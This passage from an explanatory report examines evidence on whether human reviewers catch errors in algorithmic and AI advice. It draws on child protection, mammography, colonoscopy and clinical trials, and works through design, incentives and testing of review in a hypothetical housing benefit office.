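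In their meeting notes, teams with the score wrote more often about siblings and custody, and about how the new report related to earlier ones. The software summarised a family's past contact with the authorities but took no account of the new allegation. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped because this summary saved the teams some searching and let them focus more on the allegation. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss.

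Before the trial, managers had also prepared staff to disagree with the score by going through examples in which following it would be a mistake. A child with a long history could score high even though the new call described nothing that met the legal definition of abuse, and a child with no history could score low despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse.

Grimon and Mills conclude that people and software together did better than either would have done alone. Their evidence is weaker for the comparison with software alone, because the law ruled out a trial in which software made the decisions. The researchers instead modelled a rule that would investigate the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the software. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, people using the software did better than the rule, but by less than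 the margin of error.

The findings on inequality are also uncertain. The gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others shrank by an estimated 50 to 80 percent, but the data are also consistent with no change. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result, but it was caused by a problem with a statistical command. Teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. This difference largely disappeared when teams had the score, but the sample included only 170 Black children.

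Caseworkers can also ignore a tool. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe an earlier large pilot that randomised access to software recommending employment programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely disregarded the software. A high override rate like this might only mean that nobody found the tool useful, rather than that caseworkers were overseeing it closely.

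### Doctors given wrong advice

Automation bias is easiest to see when researchers plant errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20 percent correctly and the most experienced about 45 percent.

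*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 clinicians on written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Their diagnostic accuracy without AI was 73 percent. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Explanations of what the biased model was responding to did not significantly reduce this loss. On these figures, the advice would stop improving overall accuracy once the output was biased in about one case in five.

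Qazi and colleagues (2025) extended this result to chatbots and to doctors trained in AI. They ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who saw ChatGPT recommendations with planted errors in three of six cases scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those who saw recommendations without errors. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it did not fully protect them from the errors.

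### Screening with real patients

Results from cancer screening trials look much better, partly because the trials test a whole way of working on ordinary patients. In Sweden's MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening in which software sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. With the software, one radiologist read most of the scans and two read the riskiest.

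Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. It needed 44 percent fewer readings and produced hardly any more false alarms. Finding more cancers doesn't prove a benefit, because some would never have caused harm, so the trial team also counted cancers that were diagnosed between screening rounds. In results published in 2026, these were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

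MASAI shows that radiologists with software can outperform radiologists without it, but not how often they correct the software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025), a German study of about 463,000 women, comes closer to measuring this. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists accepted about 1,100 of nearly 4,000 alerts, and the accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

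In this arrangement, the software checks the person's decision, whereas Dratsch's radiologists saw the AI's suggestion while making theirs. The German radiologists rejected most of the alerts, so they were not simply deferring to the software. But they chose when to use it, which makes the study's overall comparison of detection rates less reliable than MASAI's.

### Doctor, AI or both

A fuller test compares the doctor alone, the AI alone and the two together. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked on difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only their usual resources scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had access to it mostly failed to benefit from its better answers.

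In a second trial by the same group, published in 2025, 92 doctors worked through written cases about what to do next for a patient. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, to about the level GPT-4 reached alone. The doctors benefited more from the software than in the first trial, but still didn't measurably improve on it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so doctors might have even less to add to a current model. However, written cases favour software because someone has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts.

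Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) conducted a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. This fits the condition at the start of the section that an override is more likely to be a mistake when the software is more accurate.

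Later work has not overturned that average, but it has narrowed its implications for designers. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from before mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so the pattern now predicts losses on more of them. The Colorado trial shows how a combination can still work when people have important information the software lacks. MASAI found a benefit from changing which scans get a second reader, which a comparison of one doctor with one model would miss.

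### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Reviewers can correct software only while they can still do the task themselves. Losing that ability through reliance on a machine is called deskilling. The best-known medical evidence for it concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that may become cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. In 1,443 examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the software was introduced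 and in 22.4 percent afterwards, on days when it was off.

On days when the software was on, the figure was 25.3 percent. Detection was lower on both kinds of day than before AI was introduced, but a comparison of only those days would suggest that AI improved it by about three points. If exposure to AI caused the fall, earlier randomised trials may have overstated its benefits, because the doctors working without AI in those trials may already have come to depend on it.

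Other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done without AI. The patients may therefore have been different, and the doctors more rushed. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall.

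Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had practised for 27 years on average. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when it is off. If so, the doctors may have kept the skill but looked less carefully, which would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed doctors at a single centre for three years after the centre installed AI in half its examination rooms. The study compared 4,712 patients, matching those in rooms with AI to similar patients in rooms without it. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept their high detection rate without AI, and weaker ones stayed about the same. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025),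 calls this reassuring but points out that some of the software's developers were on the research team.

The editorial also says that the Polish decline was largest among less experienced doctors, but the Polish paper does not show this. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the largest falls were at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates. That pattern could partly be due to chance, since unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

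Deskilling is a real possibility, but the two studies do not establish it. Neither examined beginners, who may never learn to work unaided if they have AI from their first day. An institution that relies on staff to take over when the software fails has good reason to measure how well they perform without it.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from what the reviewers had to work with.

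| Experiment | What reviewers knew that the software didn't | How often the software was wrong | Could reviewers spot an error in a single case? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Nothing about the applicants | 8 to 16 percent, by the researchers' own measure | Rarely, though they could see its preferences | Paid online task |
| Wilson and colleagues | Nothing about the candidates | No choice among the four good candidates was wrong | No | Paid online task |
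| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Details of the call | Some scores, because of a fault | Sometimes, if the score didn't fit the case | Real cases |
| Grimon and Mills | The new allegation | It ranked two children correctly about 76 percent of the time | Sometimes, if the score didn't fit the allegation | Real cases |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Nothing about the patients | 12 of 50 suggestions | Yes, with enough skill | Laboratory |

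(For the Colorado score, "correctly" means that a child who later entered foster care had a higher score than one who did not.)

How well people correct algorithmic advice seems to depend most on whether they have information the system lacks. The social workers who corrected scores knew about the call or the allegation. In the hiring experiments, people saw the same facts as the software and had little basis for a better answer. The caseworker in the invented housing benefit office, who has a summary and a score, is much closer to the people in the hiring experiments. Grimon and Mills suggest deliberately limiting what the software takes in, so that staff know where their own expertise lies. They did not test this, and keeping staff useful this way could make the software much less accurate.

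This advantage may also shrink. The Colorado software did not use the text of new allegations because the county didn't upload it to the state's servers. A current language model could read that text along with the family's history, and workers would need other information to keep their advantage, such as what they learned from talking with the teacher who called.

**The error rate** affects both the value of overriding and the reviewer's alertness. Almost a quarter of the suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so reviewers had frequent reminders to check. Reviewers of a good system might see an error only every few weeks, so they may be less vigilant than laboratory figures suggest.

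Reviewers can use what they know to correct an error that is visible in a single case, such as a score of 2 beside a clear allegation of abuse. If an algorithm favors one group among equally good candidates, even a careful reviewer won't notice by looking at cases one at a time. Someone has to compare many decisions to find the bias.

Experiments can understate or overstate how well people correct algorithmic advice at work. People doing an online task for a few dollars have little reason to consider a stranger's résumé carefully, whereas the Colorado teams had legal duties, colleagues to argue with and a real child to think about. But participants in experiments also have no backlog, and no manager who notices how often they disagree with the software. The naviHealth staff who reportedly risked discipline for departing from a predicted length of stay might have reviewed predictions very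 well in an experiment.

### Dignity and accountability

These experiments measured injuries, cancers, test scores and who was chosen, but not how the affected people felt about their treatment. When a Colorado team decided not to investigate, the family often never learned that anyone had reported them. A fall in injuries is a strong reason to give teams the score, but it can't show whether a mother who was visited received reasons she could understand, or whether anyone listened to her.

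The Polish colonoscopy trial raises a similar issue, because it could switch AI on or off by date without asking patients for consent. That may well be acceptable for an approved device that poses little risk. But whether patients should have a say is a question about respect that can't be settled by measuring detection rates.

The experiments show just as little about accountability. The Joint Research Centre's professionals earned more for good choices, but no rejected applicant could demand an explanation from them. The Colorado teams had superiors and legal duties whether or not they worked with the score, so the trial could not show what difference these made. The software gave the teams no reasons for a particular score, so they could not have passed any on to a family. The teams decided unanimously, which may have improved their judgement but made it harder to say who should answer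 for a mistake.

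## Giving reviewers the means to disagree

The Colorado child protection teams had the information, time and authority to depart from a risk score. Asking the caseworker in the hypothetical housing benefit office to use more judgement will achieve little unless the office also changes the job to provide all three.

### Four conditions for useful oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four conditions that a person must meet to reduce a system's risks. *Causal power* means the person can take an action that makes a relevant difference. *Epistemic access* means they know enough about the system and the case to notice a risk and choose the right action. *Self-control* means they can decide on an action and carry it out, and *fitting intentions* means they want to do the job properly. A caseworker who notices a wrong income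 figure and could correct it may still let it through if they are exhausted or don't care.

| Condition | What the office must supply | How its absence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Ways to change, halt or reverse a decision, and the authority to use them | Overrides don't change the letter, or a manager routinely undoes them |
| Understanding of the system and the case | The original documents, a list of the software's known weaknesses, and training in the benefit rules | Reviewers can't say why they agreed, or their reasons repeat the summary |
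| Self-control | A manageable caseload, breaks and varied work | Reviewers get faster and disagree less towards the end of a shift |
| Fitting intentions | Goals that reward correct decisions, and no conflicting duties | Overrides fall when a deadline or target approaches |

Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Another would be an override that sends the claim back to the same software, which then refuses it again. They distinguish these from options that work but are unattractive. If overriding means filling in a long form, the caseworker can still do it but has less reason to.

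Reviewers who lack power can also seem to lack knowledge. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than those with a meaningful choice. If reviewers say "I don't really understand these cases," their office should therefore check what they have the power to change before it books more training.

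Reviewers' self-control depends partly on how their jobs are designed. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* cites cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 warning that even motivated people struggle to keep watching for rare events. A caseworker who approves 95 correct claims in a row faces this difficulty.

The conditions can be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. An office can make a rough estimate by giving experienced officers some difficult claims and recording which documents they open and how long they take.

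### Oversight beyond the single case

Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions sees only one claim at a time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that also covers the people who look across cases. Its *task layer* contains the task, the AI system, anyone who does the task with it, and the organisation's rules and procedures. Its *oversight layer* contains the job of supervising the task layer, the people assigned to that job, their tools and their working arrangements. Overseers monitor the task layer, assess the risk and decide whether to act. If they intervene, they then monitor the effects.

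The oversight layer has at least three parts. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across cases and changes the software or how people use it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. In the framework's hospital example, an AI checks head scans for bleeding. A radiologist corrects one patient's report, while senior radiologists and safety staff look for recurring errors and can suspend the AI. Compliance officers and regulators can order retraining or withdraw the AI's certification.

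In the housing benefit office, the task layer consists of the software and caseworkers who assess claims, the benefit rules and the daily caseload. The oversight layer could look like this:

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Caseworker | Benefits manager and data analyst | Legal officer, outside auditor |
| Monitor | One claim, with its payslips and score | Weekly overrides, successful appeals and error rates | Complaints, audits and reports from the other overseers |
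| Assess the risk | Is the figure wrong, and what would a wrong refusal do to this tenant? | Do errors cluster in one group, document type or software version? | Is the office breaking the law or its contract? |
| Decide | Accept, change or refer the claim | Keep, restrict or suspend the software | Accept the practice or require a change |
| Intervene | Correct the figure and the decision | Change the threshold, have the vendor fix the fault, reopen affected claims | Order retraining or stop the system |

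These overseers need ways to contact each other. A caseworker who spots a yearly bonus entered as monthly pay can help one tenant, but reporting the error to the manager could help everyone with the same kind of payslip.

Gaube and colleagues allow one person to work in both layers, as the radiologist does when reading a scan and checking the AI. Sterz and colleagues think this can create a role conflict. For example, a hiring manager who must invite only the strongest candidates may be reluctant to correct an unfair ranking by inviting people who look weaker on paper. In the benefits office, a manager whose bonus depends on fast processing should not be the only person who can suspend the software.

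The framework came out of a research seminar, and Gaube and colleagues tried it by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they noticed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore expose gaps on paper, but nobody has yet shown that organisations using it cause less harm.

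### How many cases people can review

Suppose the office's software now processes 600 claims a day, and five reviewers each work six hours. Together they have 1,800 minutes, or 3 minutes per claim. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, they can review only 150 claims a day.

Twelve minutes is a reasonable time for a complicated case. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning et al., 2025), doctors working with AI spent an average of 10 to 12 minutes on difficult written cases. By contrast, participants in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

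The office therefore has to choose which 150 claims to review. Suppose 30 of the 600 outputs are wrong. A random sample of 150 would contain an average of 30 × 150/600 = 7.5 errors. If the office can rank claims by risk, and the top 150 contain 60 percent of the errors, reviewers will see 18 errors.

Reviewers can miss errors in the claims they check. If a 12-minute review catches 80 percent of the errors it covers, the ranked sample yields about 14 corrections and the random sample 6. A 3-minute look at all 600 claims would have to catch 48 percent of the errors to match the ranked sample, but only 20 percent to match the random one. Random review is thus a poor way to catch errors, though it is a good way to estimate how many there are.

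Ranking leaves 12 wrong outputs among the 450 claims that nobody reads. If the ranking relies on the software's own confidence, its most confident mistakes will be among those unread claims every day. The office could review the top 120 claims and a random 30 from the rest. If the top 120 contain 16 errors, the random 30 will add about one more on average. The office would see about 17 errors a day instead of 18, but it would regularly check a sample of the lower-ranked claims.

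The law may limit this choice. If a person must decide every refusal and the software proposes 200 a day, proper review takes 40 hours a day and needs seven reviewers. Reviewing all 600 claims would take 20 reviewers. An office that can't pay for the review it has promised can automate less or openly leave low-risk approvals unreviewed. If it instead spreads 1,800 minutes across all 600 claims, or three minutes each, the review will probably be nominal.

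### Judging before seeing the advice

Reviewers who see the software's answer first may judge the case in light of it, an effect known as anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, experts' final estimates moved on average about halfway from their initial judgement to the AI's. An expert who started at 40 percent and saw advice of 60 percent would end up near 50. Moving halfway is sensible if the expert and the AI are about equally accurate, but it also moves a good estimate halfway towards a bad suggestion.

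A common remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's. Everett and colleagues tested this with 70 doctors. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent, those who answered first scored 82 percent, and doctors using only conventional resources scored 75 percent. The overall difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, but the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

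Answering before they saw the AI's opinion did not improve the doctors' scores, but it showed what the AI had changed. After seeing the opinion, doctors improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. A benefits office could make the same comparison only if it stored each reviewer's first answer.

The extra step added 57 seconds per case, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the procedure, it added 92 seconds. Adding 92 seconds to a 12-minute review would reduce the office's capacity from 150 claims a day to about 133.

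The AI must not see the reviewer's answer either, or it may repeat that answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of language models on 61 published medical cases. They first gave the AI only the case, then added an expert's reasoning but told the AI to do its own analysis. The share of runs in which the AI and the expert had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 66 to 94 percent. When the expert's reasoning omitted the correct diagnosis, the AI became less likely to include it, by 5 percentage points on average and by 30 for GPT-4o, an older model. Gemini 3 Pro was hardly affected. Still, the safest design is to lock the reviewer's answer and send the AI only the file.

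Even two independent answers don't guarantee a fair comparison. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* that psychologists trusted and accepted AI recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. If reviewers treat agreement as proof and disagreement as a software fault, the advice adds little, so sending disagreements to a colleague would help.

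### Showing uncertainty and giving reasons

Dovetail reports that pharmacists who helped design a tool for checking pills wanted to know when the AI was unsure and which pills it most often confused with the one in front of them. This information shows reviewers where to look. For the benefits office, "the income could be £1,140 or £1,740 because the scan is blurred" is more useful than "confidence: 82 percent".

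*First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which displaying a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it. This works only if the scores are accurate, so that about 80 percent of the outputs marked "80 percent" are correct. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), some doctors disliked seeing several different treatments with similar confidence, while others wrote that the AI's advice had made them think harder about the patient. Only six or seven of the 158 people who left comments made each point, so the comments can give designers ideas but don't show how common either reaction is. If the evidence really doesn't favour one treatment, hiding this would make the display worse, even though doctors would be more comfortable with it.

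Explanations help less than their popularity suggests. They barely reduced the harm from biased advice in the study of breathing failure discussed earlier, and *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, cites evidence that explanations lead users to overestimate a model's accuracy. Partial explanations, which leave some of the work to the reader, may help. They reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions in the two experiments of *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, on finding shortest paths and correcting text.

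Access to the underlying data may matter more than an explanation. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) recommend in *Check the box!* that recruiters be shown data in less aggregated form, after finding that people who saw highly aggregated data spent less time on that part of the screen. In the benefits office, a link from the income figure to the payslip would let the caseworker check the figure, while a fluent explanation of why the tenant earns too much could easily repeat the software's error.

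### Forced pauses

Some designs use cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers wait, write a reason or consider an alternative before they can accept an output. Recent results are discouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings about manipulative chatbot advice on 150 people. Without a warning, participants followed the advice 71.7 percent of the time. A simple warning at the right moment reduced this to 53.7 percent, but also requiring a written response added no detectable benefit. With 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Its tasks also involved planning a trip and a presentation, where participants had less at stake than a caseworker's clients do. *AI Watchdog* cites another 2026 study in which cognitive forcing failed to correct for biased AI advice on mental health emergencies.

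Earlier results were more promising. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an experiment with 199 people, forcing measures reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. They most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the forcing measures also reduced reliance on correct advice. Participants disliked the measures too, though a researcher quoted by *Communications of the ACM* thinks professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate them better.

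A pause on every case is hard to justify because it takes time, and reviewers can learn to sit through it or type "reviewed and agreed". The office would do better to interrupt reviewers only when there is something specific to check, such as an income figure that has doubled since last year.

### Second readers and hard cases

A second reader helps most when the first reader's mistakes are partly due to chance. Suppose one reader catches 60 percent of the errors they see. Two independent readers would catch 84 percent (1 − 0.4²), but the office could then review only 75 claims a day instead of 150. With one reader per claim, the office would catch about 11 of the 18 errors in the top 150 claims. Two readers per claim would catch more only if the top 75 contained at least 13 of those errors.

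The calculation assumes that the second reader doesn't know the first one's answer and that the two don't tend to miss the same things. If both rely on the same faulty summary, the second reading adds almost nothing. Reserving the second reader for the riskiest cases, as in the MASAI trial, saves time and still keeps radiologists in practice.

Software can pass hard cases to people instead of advising on every case. Sterz and colleagues describe *conformal prediction*, in which the software proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. The software decides alone if the set has one answer, and a person chooses among the answers if it has several. On some tasks, restricting people to the set made decisions more accurate.

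At a 95 percent setting, up to one set in 20 may omit the correct answer. The guarantee is also an average, so the software could fail far more often for self-employed tenants than for salaried ones. Reviewers should therefore be free to choose an answer outside the set, and someone should check error rates by group.

When the software gives no advice, the screen should show why. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) notes that people always interpret missing advice according to why they think it is missing. A caseworker who thinks the system has crashed will treat the claim differently from one who knows that two documents conflict.

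Reviewers also need a way to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy. In one of its experiments, the advice raised accuracy by 6 to 7 percentage points, so the added confidence had some basis. But an office that depends on reviewers to refer difficult claims should let them choose "unsure" before they see the advice, and should not count a referral as unfinished work.

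### Incentives that reward agreement

A good screen isn't enough if reviewers are penalized for using it to disagree. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. Suppose accepting an output takes 2 minutes and overriding it takes 17, including the report. A reviewer with six hours and a target of 100 claims can then override at most 10 and still meet the target, however many outputs are wrong. The reviewer is under this pressure even though no manager has told them to agree. A target tied directly to the software's output, like the one naviHealth reportedly set for lengths of stay, would put even more pressure on reviewers.

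Penalties work in a similar way. Let *q* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that an output is wrong. If a mistaken override costs the reviewer *a* and a mistaken acceptance costs *b*, overriding is in the reviewer's interest only when

*q* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If mistaken overrides and mistaken acceptances carry equal penalties, the reviewer should override when the output is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for a mistaken override is nine times as large, the reviewer needs to be more than 90 percent sure that the output is wrong. If the office blames the software for every mistaken acceptance, the reviewer faces no penalty for accepting a wrong output and never gains by overriding. Rewarding overrides would lead reviewers to reverse correct decisions too.

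Extra paperwork can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing. The British Home Office uses a tool named Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend immigration actions. According to Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained internal documents, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Lawyers for affected migrants say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. The Home Office replied that it has no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, according to the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Both accounts can be true, because an official with no target still saves time by accepting a recommendation and leaves no reasons that anyone could later criticise. Privacy International complained to the ICO in August 2025.

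Reasons for overrides help the people responsible for systemic oversight learn what the software gets wrong. But Sterz and colleagues point out that reviewers may let an output stand if they expect to have trouble justifying an override in a report. The office could ask for a short reason whether reviewers override or accept the output. At 1 minute each, reasons for 150 claims would take two and a half of the team's 30 hours. To save time, the office could require reasons for every override and a random fifth of acceptances, as long as reviewers don't know in advance which ones. Each reason should cite a document in the file, or reviewers will soon paste the same sentence into every case.

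Reminding reviewers of their responsibility is even easier, but it may not work. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, people checked more thoroughly when told about possible system errors, but not when told they were responsible for the decision. Those who checked more thoroughly also tended to make better choices of applicants.

Training can build on this by having reviewers practise on known errors, as the managers in Colorado did. It can also become a formality if an office records that everyone attended and treats automation bias as solved. The doctors in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training. If the examples contain only obvious mistakes, reviewers will learn to look for those and approve everything else. A better set would include errors visible only in the original documents, along with correct outputs that look odd, so that reviewers don't learn to override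 whatever surprises them. The office should replace the examples whenever the software changes, because a new version may no longer make the old mistakes.

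## Testing whether human review works

An office can give its reviewers time, documents and authority and still not know whether they improve its decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that call for such oversight. It finds that people often can't do the job the policies give them, and that because the policies assume they can, agencies find it easier to adopt flawed systems. An agency that would struggle to defend a system on its merits can point to an employee with the authority to overrule it. Encouraging more overrides doesn't solve this, because a reviewer who can't tell good outputs from bad ones will override the wrong cases.

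Relying on human review can also make the software worse. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect staff to catch its defects.

Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review that case democratically, and the agency could adopt the system only if it won approval.

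Walter (2023) argues in *Human Oversight Done Right* that imperfect review may still be better than none, citing the Allegheny County staff who overruled many faulty risk scores. He overstates Green's position by describing him as wanting to abandon oversight, since Green's proposal allows any oversight supported by evidence. Walter also wants mandatory tests, so the two differ less than he suggests.

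The meaning of "none" remains in dispute. If the software will run anyway, a reviewer who catches a third of its errors and does no damage is worth having. But if the office would never have bought the software without the promise of review, the fair comparison is with caseworkers deciding claims without the software. Johann Laux notes in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that no general assessment of overseers' reliability exists, so an office has to test its own reviewers.

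### How to run the tests

The first test compares caseworkers alone, software alone, and caseworkers reviewing the software. The invented housing benefit office could take several hundred closed claims and have two senior officers use the full file to agree on the right answer to each. It would then randomly assign the claims to caseworkers, some of whom see the software's output and some of whom don't. The software runs on every claim, and the office records its answers even when the caseworker doesn't see them.

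An office that already uses the software can start with a simpler test, which Walter calls the most elementary. The office compares the actual outcomes with those that would have followed if reviewers had accepted every output. To do this, it has to store both the software's original output and the reviewer's decision.

In the second test, the office plants errors in some of the outputs in the test files, for example by entering a yearly bonus as monthly pay, and leaves the others correct. It then records the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override and, separately, the share of correct outputs they override. Airport security has a way to do this during ordinary work. EDPS describes software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the screener whether they caught or missed one. A benefits office could add fictional claims to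 the queue in the same way, as long as it removes them before anyone sends a letter or a payment.

Planted errors test only the mistakes that somebody thought of, so the office also needs to audit real outcomes. An experienced officer decides a random sample of finished claims again, without knowing what the software or the reviewer concluded. The sample should include claims that reviewers accepted, claims they overrode, and claims nobody reviewed. This measures the software's error rate on real claims, which planted errors can't do. Frequent reversals on appeal are another warning sign.

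EDPS points out that audits usually find an error only after it has caused harm. It recommends auditing representative samples, with more checking where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

The office should repeat these tests periodically, and whenever the software or the caseload changes. It can also switch the software off for a day to see whether staff can still take over. Gaube and colleagues count such takeovers as one of the ways oversight reduces harm.

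### A review that adds errors

Suppose the office tests its reviewers on 200 claims and plants errors in 40 of them. Reviewers override 18 of the 40 wrong outputs and 16 of the 160 right ones. In live use, the software is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 claims. If reviewers behave as they did in the test, the results are as follows.

| | Wrong outputs | Right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Test claims | 40 | 160 |
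| Overrides in the test | 18 (45%) | 16 (10%) |
| Live claims, per 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Effect of review on live claims | Removes 22.5 errors | Adds 95 errors |

Reviewers correct 22.5 errors per 1,000 claims but introduce 95, so the total rises from 50 to 122.5. They are far more likely to override a wrong output than a right one, but there are 19 times as many right outputs.

Review breaks even when it removes as many errors as it adds. With *e* again for the software's error rate, *c* for the share of errors caught and *w* for the share of right outputs overturned, that happens at

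*w* = *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*) = 0.45 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 2.4%

Reviewers who catch 45 percent of the errors must therefore overturn fewer than about 1 in 42 correct outputs, but these reviewers overturn 1 in 10.

Chance can't easily explain the result. With so few test claims, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 60 percent, and the rate of wrong overrides from 6 to 16 percent. Even at the favourable end of both ranges, review would remove about 30 errors and add 59. (The ranges would be wider if only two or three reviewers took the test, since one person's habits affect many claims.)

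Suppose caseworkers without the software get 130 claims in 1,000 wrong. A study that compared only caseworkers with and without the software would report a small improvement, from 130 errors to 122.5, but would not show that the software alone makes 50.

### When one kind of error is worse

So far the calculation has treated all errors as equal, but a wrongful denial usually does more harm than a wrongful approval. Let a wrongful denial be *k* times as bad.

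If all 1,000 outputs are proposed refusals, every override is an approval. Review then removes 22.5 wrongful denials and adds 95 wrongful approvals, so it does more good than harm if

22.5 × *k* > 95, or *k* > 4.2

At *k* = 5, the break-even rate of wrong overrides rises fivefold, to about 11.8 percent, so these reviewers pass with their rate of 10 percent. If all 1,000 outputs are proposed approvals, reviewers who behave the same way remove 22.5 wrongful approvals and add 95 wrongful denials. Review then fails at *k* = 1, and by a much wider margin at *k* = 5.

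An office that handles both should therefore test refusals and approvals separately. It should also choose *k* before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick a value that justifies the existing procedure. *k* can't be determined by experiment. Green's public review would be a good place to debate it, because tenants and taxpayers may judge the harms very differently.

### Spotting errors and being willing to act

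A reviewer who overrides too few wrong outputs may be unable to recognise them, or may recognise them but hesitate to override them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates these problems using signal detection theory, which describes judgements based on unclear evidence.

We can model a reviewer as feeling some amount of suspicion about each output. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some errors look ordinary and some correct outputs look odd. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer's suspicion separates wrong outputs from right ones. *Response bias* is how readily the reviewer overrides an output at a given level of suspicion.

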